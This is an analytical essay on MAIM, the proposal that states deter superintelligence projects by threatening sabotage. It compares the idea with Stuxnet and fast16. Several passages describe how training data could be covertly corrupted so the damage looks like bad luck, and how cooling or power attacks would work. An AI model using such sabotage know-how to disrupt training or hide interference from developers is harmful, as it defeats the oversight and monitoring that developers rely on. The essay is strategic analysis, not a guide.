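# Sabotage, Cyber Operations and Deterrence by Mutual AI Malfunction

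## The proposal to deter AI projects by threatening sabotage

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is a proposed form of deterrence between states that compete in artificial intelligence. A state that tries to win decisive power over others through AI should expect its rivals to sabotage the project before it succeeds, and if every state expects this, none has much reason to try. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) proposed the idea in March 2025 in *Superintelligence Strategy*, a paper on AI and national security. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy nonprofit. Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang then ran Scale AI, which prepares training data for AI developers.

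*Superintelligence Strategy* describes MAIM as already the default condition among the great powers, because AI projects are easy to damage and rivals have strong reasons to damage them. It also advises governments to maintain this condition deliberately and make it safer. A reader can accept the description and reject the advice, for example by believing that states will attack each other's AI projects and should therefore agree to stop.

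Hendrycks and colleagues wrote partly against a rival strategy, an American "Manhattan Project" to reach superintelligence first and give the United States a monopoly on it. By superintelligence they mean AI that is vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. In a podcast that month, Frazier, Hendrycks and Patja's *Dan Hendrycks on National Security in the Age of Superintelligent AI* (2025), Hendrycks objected that China had nearly caught up, so nobody could count on a long lead. He also argued that nobody could hide such a project, because satellites would spot a giant data centre in the desert and people would notice if several hundred top researchers vanished. Hendrycks and colleagues instead propose a strategy with three parts: deterrence, nonproliferation (keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists and other rogue actors), and competitiveness in the economy and the armed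 forces.

### What there is to sabotage

An AI model is stored as a very large file of numbers called weights. Before training, the weights hold nothing useful. During training, computers run the model on enormous quantities of text and other data, measure how far its output is from what the developers want, and adjust the weights slightly to reduce the error. They repeat this a great many times. Later stages reward the model for solving problems in mathematics, programming and other fields.

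For a leading model, this work uses tens of thousands of specialised chips or more, which run in step in data centres for weeks or months. A large data centre draws as much electricity as a city and needs a powerful cooling system because the chips turn nearly all of that electricity into heat.

An attacker could target the training data, software, weights, chips, cooling, power supply, building or staff, or the factories that make the chips. The damage depends on the target. Corrupted data can leave the developers with a poor model and no clear sign of the cause. A failure of cooling or power stops the work at once. Ruined chips are harder to recover from, because *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) judges the supply chains for the best AI hardware so fragile that powerful states could block them for months or years. The essay, which Hendrycks wrote with Adam Khoja,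 a researcher at the Center for AI Safety, replies to critics of the original paper.

Sabotage mostly delays a project, because none of these attacks removes what the engineers have learned or reaches a copy of the weights stored elsewhere.

### Terms from the study of deterrence

Sabotage is the deliberate damage or disruption of a project, while espionage only collects information. A spy who can read a developer's files may also be able to change them, but governments have long treated the two very differently. States spy on each other constantly and rarely regard it as grounds for war. A covert action is an operation whose sponsor intends to stay hidden, or at least to be able to deny responsibility, even if everyone notices the effects.

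Deterrence discourages an act by changing what someone expects to follow from it. Deterrence by denial makes the act likely to fail, as a good lock discourages a burglar. Deterrence by punishment relies on the threat of harm beyond failure, such as a prison sentence. MAIM rests mainly on denial, since a state that races for superintelligence loses the project and the money and time spent on it. Punishment enters only at the top of the proposal's scale of responses, where states threaten things unrelated to AI.

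A red line is the act that a deterring state says will trigger its response. Hendrycks and colleagues do not want to draw one around AI in general, and Hendrycks and Khoja concede that a rival would learn nothing useful from a threshold as vague as "AGI" (artificial general intelligence). Their main example is an intelligence recursion, meaning fully autonomous AI research in which AI systems design their own successors. AI that assists human researchers, as it already does at every leading developer, would not cross the line.

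The last distinction is between preventive force, which is used against a threat that may arise later, and pre-emptive force, which is used against an attack that is about to happen. States and lawyers have generally found pre-emption much easier to defend. The proponents of MAIM use both terms. The 2025 paper refers to preventive sabotage, while Hendrycks and Khoja, writing six months later, say states would "preemptively sabotage" projects they perceive as imminent threats. "Preventive" is the more accurate term for most of what the proponents describe, because a rival that is building a superintelligence has not yet attacked anyone and may never do so. Hendrycks and Khoja would answer that the bid for total dominance is itself the aggression and can count as an act of war.

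### The argument, step by step

The reasoning starts from a dilemma described in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49*. A state that builds superintelligence either keeps control of it and can undermine its rivals' security, or loses control of it and endangers everyone. A rival government has reason to fear both outcomes, so it doesn't have to decide which is more likely.

States fear a rival's controlled superintelligence chiefly because of the weapons it could produce. A state with sole access to superhuman scientists and engineers could develop new arms faster than others could counter them. AI might help make the oceans transparent, in Hendrycks's phrase, so that one side could locate the other's missile submarines, or it might help design a missile defence that works. Either advance would weaken the other side's second strike, its ability to retaliate after a nuclear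 attack, and so remove the main restraint on its enemy. Hendrycks and Khoja put less weight on any single weapon than on the leading state's general advantage of continually making breakthroughs sooner than its rivals in every field at once.

A state's promise to use its superintelligence only for peaceful purposes would do little to reassure its rivals. In the paper's example, Russia would find little comfort in such a promise from the United States.

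The worry about loss of control centres on intelligence recursion, because humans would supervise so little of it. In the interview with Frazier and colleagues, Hendrycks gave the example of OpenAI, with about 200 researchers, developing an AI that does research as well as they do. It could then run 100,000 copies, each working at 100 times human speed, which in theory would match the labour of ten million researchers, or 50,000 times the original staff. The true gain would be smaller, since the copies and their experiments would compete for the same chips, but even a small fraction of it would speed up research sharply. That could turn a lead of a few months into one that no rival could close, and produce systems that nobody understood well enough to control.

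The authors infer from this that rivals will act, because they think no great power would do nothing while another approached a capability that could end its independence. They give less support for this step than for the dilemma. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that intelligence agencies and military cyber commands are already tasked with spying on rivals' technology and preparing to disrupt it, and that many American security analysts know the arguments about superintelligence. They assume that Chinese analysts know them equally well. This makes it plausible that states will prepare attacks. But nobody has direct evidence about whether a head of government would order one on uncertain information and at the risk of war, so any answer is a political judgement.

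The next step in the argument is that an attack would work. The largest data centres are too big and give off too much heat to hide or bury easily, and above ground they are vulnerable to missiles. Burying one would add years to construction, greatly increase the cost, make cooling difficult, and give rivals the whole building period to interfere. It would also not stop hackers or saboteurs on the staff.

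Hendrycks and Khoja say that security at most AI companies is weak, and Hendrycks explained in the podcast why it would be slow to improve. To keep out a superpower, a company might have to require security clearances and dismiss many of its foreign researchers. Hendrycks said that a double-digit percentage of the top researchers at the leading American companies are Chinese nationals, and that Beijing could put pressure on them through relatives at home. He added that this did not make them spies. Dismissing them would cripple the company. Security also takes money, people and time that could otherwise go toward faster development, so a state that secures its project falls behind its rivals.

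If rivals have the motive and the means to sabotage AI projects, a state that seeks dominance through AI must expect to lose its project, so it holds back. The hoped-for result is a stalemate that postpones superintelligence. States can reach it without a treaty because they need only a shared understanding of their situation.

Critics have disputed almost every step in this argument. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney restated it as three claims and two conclusions to examine the grounds for each. Delaney and Peter Wildeford have also doubted that the United States or China, probably only months apart in AI, could ever pull decisively ahead. Outsiders can check the vulnerability of present data centres, which is a matter of engineering, but the claim that states would strike and that their rivals would be deterred is a forecast about behaviour in a situation that has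 never arisen.

### The ladder of attacks

Hendrycks and colleagues arrange the possible responses as an escalation ladder, ordered from the mildest to the most violent. They call any attack on a rival's AI project a maiming attack, regardless of its severity.

Espionage is the lowest step and is not an attack. Intelligence agencies find out which projects a rival is running, how advanced they are, and where they are weak. Every step above it depends on this intelligence, because a state that misjudges a rival's progress may strike a harmless project or miss a dangerous one. Hendrycks thinks that China has little spying left to do, since American AI work is "basically an open book", and that the United States needs better intelligence on projects abroad.

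The next step is covert sabotage, in which intruders or recruited insiders tamper with the data, weights or equipment so that training produces a disappointing model. The paper compares this to Stuxnet, the malicious software that secretly damaged centrifuges in Iran's nuclear programme. Sabotage of AI training can be hard to detect because developers cannot fully predict how a training run will turn out, and runs also go wrong for innocent reasons. The victims may therefore blame themselves.

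When quiet methods are too limited, a state may turn to an overt cyberattack, for example on a data centre's cooling system or a nearby power plant. The attack is overt in the sense that the victim sees the damage immediately. The attacker can still conceal its identity, so the attack may also be a covert action in the ordinary sense of the term.

A kinetic attack uses physical force such as bombs or missiles. The paper predicts that some leaders may consider kinetic attacks on data centres if all milder measures fail, because they would see domination or destruction by one actor as worse. It also says such attacks are probably unnecessary. Hendrycks described them to Frazier as "pretty needless" for a state that has good cyberattacks available.

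The top rung of the escalation ladder is broader hostilities, in which a state threatens or attacks targets unconnected with AI and the dispute becomes part of conventional and nuclear escalation. Hendrycks and Khoja say Russia might reach this stage quickly because its AI industry is weak. If it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models, it might prefer preventive war.

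States can also use the ladder to signal to each other. A state that takes a low step shows its rival that it objects and is prepared to go further. If the rival ignores several such steps, refuses to negotiate and fortifies its data centres, the others learn something about its intentions, and Hendrycks and Khoja think that they could then justifiably consider harsher measures. An attack works as a signal only if the rival recognises it as an attack. If the engineers put a spoiled training run down to bad luck, the sabotage delays the project without warning anyone. Because this kind of sabotage is hard to recognise, it carries the least risk of open conflict but is also the worst step for sending a message.

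### How the authors would keep the threat stable

The authors concede that this state of affairs could be dangerous if left alone. States might strike too early, mistake one kind of attack for another, or hit a civilian service. Much of the paper's chapter on deterrence therefore lists precautions.

The most basic recommendation is that the escalation ladder should be common knowledge. Each side should know what the others are ready to do and in what order, so that nobody mistakes a limited cyberattack for the start of a general war. The idea comes from the Cold War, when the nuclear powers mapped the steps that led towards a launch to avoid misunderstandings. Hendrycks and Khoja defend some ambiguity about the exact thresholds. They note that American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival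 has seemed eager to find out where that limit lies. They would start with rough red lines and make them more precise through continuing talks.

A further precaution is to build large data centres far from cities. Nuclear strategists had a principle called city avoidance, under which each side aimed at the other's military bases and spared its population. Hendrycks wants the same separation for AI, so that an attack on a data centre does not harm civilians. Distance alone does not ensure this, because a remote data centre may draw on a power plant that also supplies homes. Hendrycks named nearby power plants as a target, and acknowledged that an attack would provoke more anger if it also affected cities.

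The most unusual recommendation is that states should refrain from hardening their data centres against attack. Its model is the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to strict limits on missile defences. Each side was safer while both remained vulnerable, because a country that could stop most incoming missiles might think it could strike first and survive the reply, and its enemy, fearing this, might strike before the defences were ready. By the same reasoning, a heavily fortified AI project would alarm rivals, who might attack before they lost the chance to stop it. Even rumours of fortification might provoke an attack.

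The parallel is limited because missile defences depended on large radars and launchers that each side could watch from space. A company can improve its computer security without any such visible sign, so an agreement not to do so would be very hard to check. The advice is also hard to reconcile with another part of the same strategy. The Center for AI Safety explains in its summary that developers must guard their weights like classified intelligence to keep dangerous models from terrorists. The strategy therefore requires a middle level of security, strong enough to stop criminals and terrorists but too weak to stop a superpower. Hendrycks's remarks in the podcast fit that reading. He said that protection against a superpower would take many years, undermine competitiveness and make the standoff less stable. The paper does not show that a developer could hold its security at such a level,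 and a weakness left open to a superpower may also let in other intruders.

States would also need a way to tell a threatening project from an ordinary commercial one. Most data centres run services for consumers and companies, and a strike on one of those would do great harm for no purpose. The proposal therefore calls for openness between states. Hendrycks cited the Open Skies Treaty, under which states let one another fly unarmed surveillance aircraft over their territory. Equivalents for AI would include data-centre inspections and hardware that reports where chips are.

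Inspectors might steal commercial or military secrets, so Hendrycks and Khoja propose letting AI systems do part of the inspecting. An AI inspector could examine the code and commands at a site and report only whether the operators were keeping to the agreed limits. Hendrycks and Khoja admit that this is speculative. They also raise the idea of joint off-switches, which would let rival states halt a dangerous project without attacking it. These proposals move away from sabotage and towards arms control, and they present that shift as the purpose of the scheme. They argue that wary governments will not open their data centres out of goodwill but might do so to avoid an attack.

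### How the scheme differs from nuclear deterrence

MAIM's name resembles that of mutual assured destruction, which has caused much confusion. Under mutual assured destruction, a state threatens to destroy an attacker in retaliation for a nuclear strike, and it never has to do so if deterrence holds. Under MAIM, a state disables its rival's AI project before the project is finished or has been used to do harm.

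The proponents have become clearer over time about how their proposal differs from nuclear deterrence. In March 2025, the Center for AI Safety wrote in its newsletter that the dynamic "mirrors" nuclear deterrence. Hendrycks told Frazier the same month that the acronym was largely an allusion. By September, Hendrycks and Khoja were explicitly contrasting the two, and they saw a closer comparison in the American effort to stop Iran's nuclear programme before it could produce a weapon.

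A nuclear power needs forces that can survive a first strike so that it can retaliate, but a state that relies on MAIM does not, because it intends to act before it is attacked. Nuclear retaliation also depends on knowing who attacked. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that MAIM does not depend on such attribution, because a developer who expects sabotage has reason to hold back even without knowing who would carry it out.

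In other ways, MAIM is more demanding than nuclear deterrence. A government retaliating against a nuclear strike has little room for doubt that the strike happened, but one that sabotages an AI project must rely on an estimate that its rival is close to superintelligence, that the result would be dangerous, and that little time remains. Each part of that estimate may be wrong. States would also use sabotage far more often than nuclear weapons. Nuclear deterrence succeeds when nobody fires, whereas MAIM's proponents expect states to carry out some low-level attacks as a way of communicating.

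MAIM also has a different standard of success from nuclear deterrence, which has to hold for as long as the weapons exist. Hendrycks and Khoja want MAIM to delay superintelligence for some years, until states can move to an arrangement they can verify. They add that it can be useful even against a state that refuses to stop, by slowing that state down, forcing it to spend on protection and steering it away from the riskiest methods.

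### Whether the authors advocate attacks

In an appendix to the paper that answers common questions, Hendrycks and colleagues deny that they are calling for attacks on AI projects. They say they are describing incentives that exist whether or not anyone likes them, and suggesting ways to make the result less dangerous. Hendrycks similarly told Frazier and colleagues that the account concerned where the world might be later, not what China was discussing at the time.

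The denial is accurate in that the paper never urges a government to sabotage an existing project and plainly treats missile strikes as a failure of the scheme. But the paper does urge governments to prepare for sabotage. Its chapter on maintaining MAIM recommends expanding the arsenal of cyberattacks that can disable AI projects, so that states need not resort to physical force. The paper also lists preparing cyberattacks on AI data centres among the more tractable technical tasks in national security, and an appendix proposes a measure of success that counts usable software flaws. In the podcast, Hendrycks said it would make sense for the United States to develop cyberattacks for data centres and the power plants around them, to make the deterrent more credible.

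Their allies have also treated the paper as a plan to be carried out. The advocacy site of the Center for AI Safety carries a statement that policymakers "must put this strategy into action". When Hendrycks announced the paper online in *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, a reader who admired its candour complained that it presented what its authors wanted as inevitable, and so seemed to be an attempt at a self-fulfilling prophecy.

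The complaint has some merit. A threat deters only if the other side believes it, which requires that the means exist and the will to use them seems real. Recommending the threat therefore means recommending that governments build the weapons and be prepared, in some circumstances, to use them. This position is familiar from nuclear strategy, where people have held it sincerely while hoping that nobody would ever fire. It is still a policy that must be defended on its merits. The claim that sabotage will happen anyway does not justify it, because governments that followed the advice would make sabotage more likely.

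### A forerunner, and the response of governments

The idea of attacking data centres to stop dangerous AI is older than MAIM. In 2023, Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the risk of human extinction from AI, called for a worldwide halt to training the most powerful systems. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, he wrote that states should track every relevant chip sold and "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike" if a country outside the agreement built one.

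Yudkowsky's proposal partly resembles MAIM. Both accept that a state may use force against a computing facility that has not yet harmed anyone. But Yudkowsky wanted an international agreement with no exceptions for governments or armies, and airstrikes were a means of enforcing it. He wanted nobody to frame the matter as a conflict between national interests. Hendrycks and colleagues begin with rival states that each pursue their own survival. They permit AI development short of a bid for dominance and put milder forms of sabotage well ahead of bombs.

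No government is known to have adopted MAIM as policy by December 2026. After meetings in Washington in March 2025, Hendrycks reported that American security officials who took AI seriously had received the idea well. MAIM asks each side to accept that nobody can safely win the AI race, but leaders have spoken publicly of winning it. In September 2026 President Trump said that whoever stayed ahead in the race would win the world, according to Patrika's *AI की दौड़ ही तय करेगी दुनिया का भविष्य* (2026), a report in the Indian Hindi-language press.

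Individual experts have gone further than governments. *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Jacob Stokes, who was a national security official in the Obama administration, urged the United States to prepare drills in response to China's AI development and to consider military strikes on Chinese data centres. The recommendation came from outside government and committed no one. *Irrer Vorschlag* (WinFuture, 2026), a German news report that links Stokes to the think tank CNAS, called the proposal crazy in its headline.

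Governments may be preparing such attacks in secret, and Hendrycks and Khoja think such preparation is routine work for a cyber command. Secret preparation would enable a state to sabotage a rival, but it would not amount to MAIM, which requires the rival to know about the danger and take it into account.

### Four test cases

"Sabotage" covers acts too different to judge as a group. Four hypothetical cases illustrate the differences. In each, State A is the attacker and State B owns the AI project. The two are at peace, and State B has attacked nobody. State A's intelligence services believe, on good but incomplete evidence, that State B will begin an intelligence recursion within a few months.

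The four operations have the same purpose and delay State B by roughly the same amount. They differ in whether they break anything, whether they hurt anyone, and how easily State B can tell what happened and who did it. Such effects matter greatly in international law, for example. Altering the data belongs on the rung of covert sabotage, the two attacks on cooling and power are overt cyberattacks, and the missile strike is a kinetic attack.

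1. *The altered training data.* State A secretly changes part of the data on which State B is training its model. No equipment breaks and nobody is hurt. The finished model turns out weak, State B's engineers suspect a mistake of their own, and the project loses several months.

2. *The wrecked data centre.* State A uses a cyberattack to disable the cooling in State B's main data centre. The cooling equipment and many of the chips are ruined beyond repair. The staff get out unharmed. State B knows at once that someone has attacked it, but has to work out who.

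3. *The power plant.* State A uses a cyberattack to shut down the power plant that supplies the data centre. Training stops. The same plant also supplies a town and its hospital, which has to fall back on emergency generators. Patients may die if the generators fail or the fuel runs out before the power returns.

4. *The missile strike.* State A fires a missile at the data centre, destroys it, and kills some of the people who work there. Nobody doubts where the missile came from.

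## Stuxnet and how far it resembles an attack on an AI project

Stuxnet was malicious software that damaged centrifuges at Natanz, Iran's main plant for enriching uranium, until computer-security researchers exposed it in 2010. Press reports attributed it to the United States and Israel, but neither has officially acknowledged it. Hendrycks and colleagues use it as their example of covert sabotage and write of the "relative ease" of sabotaging an AI project. But Stuxnet took great effort, and experts still dispute its results. Its target also differed from an AI developer in several ways, a few of which would make the AI developer easier to attack.

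Uranium comes in a heavier and a lighter form, and most reactors and all uranium bombs need a larger share of the lighter one than natural uranium contains. A centrifuge spins uranium gas so fast that the two begin to separate. Each machine separates them only slightly, so the operators at Natanz connected centrifuges in groups of 164, called cascades, and ran many cascades side by side. The same equipment can make fuel for a power station or, if the operators continue the separation, material for a bomb.

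### The operation

Van Dine (2017) recounts that centrifuges at Natanz began to break at unusually high rates in late 2009 and 2010. Stuxnet had taken over some of the industrial controllers, the small computers that run a plant's machinery. It made the centrifuges fail while the control room saw normal readings. In *More Stuxnet News*, Schneier repeated a New York Times comparison of this deception to a bank robbery in which the guards watch a pre-recorded tape.

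Iran's engineers therefore had good reason to blame themselves. Their centrifuge, the IR-1, was an old design that often broke even without sabotage, and the attackers seem to have counted on this. Ralph Langner, a specialist in industrial control system security, studied the code and the plant for three years. His *To Kill a Centrifuge* (2017) calls Stuxnet a "low-yield weapon". In his reading, the attackers could have wrecked hundreds of machines at once but chose to wear them out early so that the engineers would doubt their understanding of the plant.

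Stuxnet had two main versions. According to Langner's *Stuxnet's Secret Twin* (2013), the earlier one had reached Iranian control systems by 2007 and was much harder to notice. The later one could copy itself between computers, and its makers hid it less carefully. VirusBlokAda, a little-known Belarusian antivirus company, found it in 2010. The press was reporting on it by September, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Stuxnet Computer Worm* (2010).

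The later version spread far beyond Natanz. Langner puts the number of infected computers at roughly 100,000 worldwide and thinks contractors carried the software from Natanz to their other clients. Infection seldom caused damage, because Stuxnet attacked only where it found a particular arrangement of industrial equipment. But the attackers could not have called the operation off, since they had no way to disable the code on controllers it had already reached.

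### The damage

The usual estimate is that Stuxnet broke about 1,000 centrifuges. It rests on quarterly reports by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, which counted the machines at Natanz. Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010), in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, compared successive reports. In November 2009 the plant held 8,692 centrifuges, the most it had ever had. In late 2009 or early 2010 Iran replaced about 1,000 of them, or between 11 and 12 percent.

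Most of the visible trouble was in one section of 18 cascades. Twelve of these were enriching uranium in June 2009 but only six in November. By February 2010, Iran had disconnected eleven of the 18.

Officials close to the IAEA told Albright and colleagues that as many as ten percent of the centrifuges could fail in an ordinary year. At a plant the size of Natanz, that would be about 870 machines, and Natanz seems to have lost more than that in a few months. The extra failures were numerous enough to show up in the inspectors' counts, but an engineer at the plant could still have mistaken them for bad luck.

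Albright and colleagues at the Institute for Science and International Security, a research group in Washington, called their assessment preliminary. Values in Stuxnet's code closely matched those of the IR-1 centrifuge, but the researchers could not confirm that Natanz used the type of equipment Stuxnet looked for. They also considered whether Iran had installed a batch of badly made centrifuges, but that would not explain why the machines took so long to fail.

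Iranian officials gave inconsistent accounts of Stuxnet's effects. President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad said in November 2010 that hostile software had caused problems in "a limited number of our centrifuges". Days earlier Ali Akbar Salehi, the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, had said that Iranian vigilance had prevented any harm.

### The dispute over the delay

Albright and colleagues found that Natanz's output of enriched uranium rose significantly between November 2009 and February 2010, while Iran was replacing broken centrifuges, and stayed higher afterwards. They noted that output was still far below what the machines should have achieved, so the attack may have prevented a larger rise.

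Their follow-up report of February 2011 was more confident both that Stuxnet had done damage and that the damage was limited. Dawn's *Stuxnet rattled Iran but atom work goes on* (2011) quotes it as calling the effect "significant". According to extracts in the Iran Times, the report said that Stuxnet had delayed the centrifuge programme in 2010 and helped to slow its expansion, but had not delayed the build-up of low-enriched uranium. It added that losing 1,000 machines might matter more than it seemed, because Iran might have had materials for only 12,000 to 15,000 IR-1s in all. Iran had deployed about 9,000 and lost perhaps 1,000 to ordinary wear, so another 1,000 would bring the total close to 12,000.

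Ivanka Barzashka, then a researcher at King's College London, rejected the idea that Stuxnet had seriously set back Iran's nuclear programme. In *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?*, Barzashka (2013) called the evidence of damage "circumstantial and inconclusive" and argued that the attack might even have benefited Iran overall. Infosecurity Magazine's *Did Stuxnet help rather than hinder Iran's nuclear program?* gives two of her reasons: the attack made Iran protect its nuclear sites more carefully, which would make another attack harder, and Iran could continue with less attention because the rest of the world believed the programme had suffered badly. Barzashka conceded that the programme might have grown faster without Stuxnet.

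Jon Lindsay, a political scientist, took a middle position in the journal *Security Studies* in 2013. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, quotes his conclusion that Stuxnet produced at best "only a temporary slow-down in the enrichment rate itself". The institute adds that Iran's stock of low-enriched uranium grew from 839 kilograms in 2008 to 8,271 in 2013. The production rate is a better measure of Stuxnet's effect than this tenfold growth, because a stockpile keeps growing as long as a plant produces anything.

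At the other end, the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Natanz Enrichment Complex* reports that some Obama administration officials believed the attack set Iran back 18 months to two years. These officials had an obvious interest in the operation's success, because their own government had reportedly run it. Langner also estimates two years. But in 2013 he wrote that the real effect was unclear because nobody outside Iran knew how many controllers Stuxnet had infected, so his estimate can only be rough.

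Part of the disagreement is over what was delayed. Barzashka has a strong case on the output of enriched uranium, which shows no setback. Albright and colleagues have good evidence that the plant lost machines and expanded more slowly for a time. An estimate of a two-year delay presumably refers to Iran's progress towards a possible bomb, which is the hardest thing to measure because Iran does not seem to have been hurrying towards one. The IAEA's inspectors visited the plant regularly and published the number of cascades in use, but specialists using the same counts still disagreed about whether the attack had helped or hurt the attackers' cause.

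### An older program that falsified calculations

Stuxnet broke machines, but researchers have since found an older program that instead corrupted the results of calculations, which is closer to what a saboteur of AI training might do.

In April 2026 the security company SentinelOne described a program it called fast16, which dates from 2005. The Hacker News (2026) reported that fast16 altered the results of high-precision engineering software. It was also designed to spread through a whole facility, so that different computers would give equally wrong answers. An engineer who repeated a calculation on a second machine would not have noticed the error.

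SentinelOne could only suggest which engineering programs fast16 was meant for. *Fast16*, a later analysis by the security company Symantec, identified two, LS-DYNA and AUTODYN, which engineers use to simulate car crashes, the behaviour of materials, and explosions. Symantec found that fast16 interfered with simulations of high-explosive detonations, "almost certainly" to sabotage research on nuclear weapons. Zetter reports in *Experts Confirm the Fast16 Malware Was Sabotaging Nuclear Weapons Tests* that the false data would have made a simulated weapon seem to fall short of a nuclear explosion, and that Iran was the likely target.

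Symantec analysed fast16's code, which shows what its makers intended. It is still unknown whether the program ever misled a weapons designer or delayed anyone's work by even a day. But if such a program could escape public notice for about twenty years, the known cases of sabotage are probably an incomplete sample, skewed towards operations that went wrong or became careless.

Fast16 resembles the first of the four test cases, in which State A alters State B's training data. In both, the equipment works properly but the result is wrong. One difference is that an AI developer can run the finished model and see how well it performs, while a country that cannot test a nuclear weapon openly depends heavily on its simulations. The developer still cannot directly see how good the model would have been without interference.

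### One plant and many data centres

Natanz was a single plant that was hard to replace as a whole. Its machines were nearly identical, so an attack that worked on one cascade would probably work on the next. Even so, Albright and colleagues estimate that Iran replaced only about a ninth of its centrifuges.

MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) uses nearly the same figure, 11 percent, to argue against the proposal. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a nonprofit that wants an international halt to the development of superintelligence. It argues that AI hardware is a worse target than Natanz because the chips are spread over many sites, differ in make, and may be operated by several organisations. An attack that destroys equipment at one site would warn the others, which could protect themselves with measures as simple as turning off the power. MIRI concludes that such an attack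 would probably only slow a project down.

This is more convincing for a country's AI industry than for a single training run. A single run looks rather like Natanz, because its chips work in step and the developer usually wants them to be alike and close together. If attackers ruin the chips, the developer may find them harder to replace than Iran found its centrifuges. Iran could build its own centrifuges and, by Langner's count, had about 5,000 in reserve in the summer of 2010 while some 4,000 were running. No AI developer is likely to keep a reserve of advanced chips larger than the number it has in use. However, a government that thought the project vital could take chips from other companies' data centres, whereas Iran had no comparable second plant to draw on.

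Preparing an attack on an AI project would also be easier in some respects. Langner believes that the makers of Stuxnet must have tested it on working copies of Iran's centrifuges containing real uranium gas, and The New York Times reported that Israel had such machines at its nuclear site at Dimona. An attacker could buy most of the hardware used in an AI data centre, but would still need to learn how a particular developer has arranged its systems, which the developer may change several times a year. Langner notes that the earlier version of Stuxnet was so closely fitted to Natanz that later changes to the plant's layout would have made it useless.

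The risk to bystanders is greater with data centres. Stuxnet infected around 100,000 computers but searched for equipment that few of them were connected to. A commercial data centre may train a model in one hall and run a hospital's records or a bank's payments in the next, on similar machines with shared power and cooling. An attacker would have to be at least as selective as the makers of Stuxnet, even though the target would be much harder to distinguish from the systems around it.

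### Broken machines and saved copies

The owner of a broken centrifuge has to build another, but AI developers can recover work from an interrupted training run. Chips and cables routinely fail during long runs, so developers regularly save checkpoints, which are copies of the weights and everything else they need to continue. After a failure, they repair the fault and resume from the latest checkpoint.

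The damage from sabotage therefore depends mainly on how long it goes unnoticed. Suppose a training run takes twelve weeks and someone starts interfering with it at the end of week three. If the developers notice after two days, they return to an earlier checkpoint and lose two days of work, plus the time it takes to find the cause. If they notice at the end of week nine, they lose six weeks. If they never notice, they finish on time with a worse model and lose the time it takes to train a better one.

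MIRI relies on this point when it says that interference with training leads at best to a loss of progress. It acknowledges that the developers may not notice at once. But a checkpoint protects only against damage done after it was saved. If the training data is corrupted, restarting from a checkpoint trains the model on the same bad data again until someone finds the fault. In the second test case, where a cyberattack wrecks the data centre, checkpoints would save State B's work, but State B would still need chips elsewhere to continue it.

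### Hidden failures and watched training

The operators at Natanz trusted the readings on their screens, and they were used to seeing centrifuges break. AI developers watch a training run much more closely. They measure the model's errors continually, test it on sample problems, and often have forecasts from smaller models of how the large one should perform. MIRI thinks developers would plausibly notice interference long before training ended.

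The AI developer would at least notice that something was wrong, though not necessarily that anyone had caused it. Attackers must choose, as those at Natanz did, between damage large enough to matter and damage small enough to pass for bad luck. Close measurement makes that choice harder. It protects the developer best where there is something definite to measure, such as the share of programming problems a model solves, and less well where nobody is testing.

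In one small public case from the industry, ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, announced in October 2024 that it had dismissed an intern that August for maliciously interfering with the training of an AI model. According to online rumours, the interference involved more than 8,000 chips and caused losses above ten million dollars. ByteDance said that the reports were exaggerated and that its commercial services and large language models were not affected. It later sued the former intern for eight million yuan, about $1.1 million.

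This was an accusation by an employer, and the company had reasons to play down the harm. If its account is right, one junior person with ordinary access could disrupt a research team's training without a state's resources. That supports the claim by Hendrycks and Khoja that AI companies have weak security, and it suggests that using insiders may be more practical than an operation as elaborate as Stuxnet. However, the company also detected the interference, blamed a named person for it within months and said its main products were unaffected. A trained saboteur with a government's help would presumably do better than an intern, but we cannot tell from this case how much better, and successful operations of that sort would not be in the news.

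### A programme under UN demands and one that breaks no rule

When Stuxnet struck, Iran was defying the UN Security Council, which had ordered it to suspend enrichment. The IAEA was reporting on Iran's compliance with three Council resolutions (Albright, Stricker and Walrond, 2010, *IAEA Iran Safeguards Report*). Because of these resolutions, many governments already regarded the programme as illegitimate, and few had much sympathy when it suffered setbacks. The resolutions did not authorise anyone to sabotage the plant, however, and whether Stuxnet was an unlawful use of force is a separate question.

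An AI project breaks no comparable rule, since no treaty or resolution forbids a state to train a powerful model or even to begin an intelligence recursion. A state that sabotaged such a project would be enforcing its own limit against a company that was probably obeying every law that applied to it. Other governments would have less reason to tolerate the sabotage, particularly if their own citizens used the company's services.

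UN inspectors also gave the attackers information. They counted the centrifuges at Natanz and published the results every three months, so anyone could follow the plant's decline and recovery. Nobody publishes comparable figures for AI training. State A might alter State B's data and then have no reliable way to learn whether the finished model was weak, whether State B had found the problem and started again, or whether a second team elsewhere had carried on unaffected. Even with the inspectors' figures, specialists could not settle what effect Stuxnet had, so an intelligence agency without such figures should be cautious about claiming to have stopped an AI project.

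### A weaker target and an equal

Iran had no nuclear weapons and a far weaker military than the United States. It responded to the attack, but it could not threaten either of the suspected attackers with anything close to what they could do in return. Lindsay argues from Stuxnet that cyberattacks of that quality slightly increase the power of the stronger side, because they take skills and resources that strong states have. Many people had expected cyberattacks to help weak states against strong ones.

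The proponents of MAIM have in mind a contest between the United States and China, which both have nuclear weapons and large cyber forces. Each could retaliate by sabotaging the other's AI projects, and each is better placed than Iran was to find and remove an intrusion. Lindsay thinks that the difficulty of building weapons like Stuxnet makes defence more feasible than people generally assume, and a state as strong as its attacker can put more resources into defence than a weaker one can.

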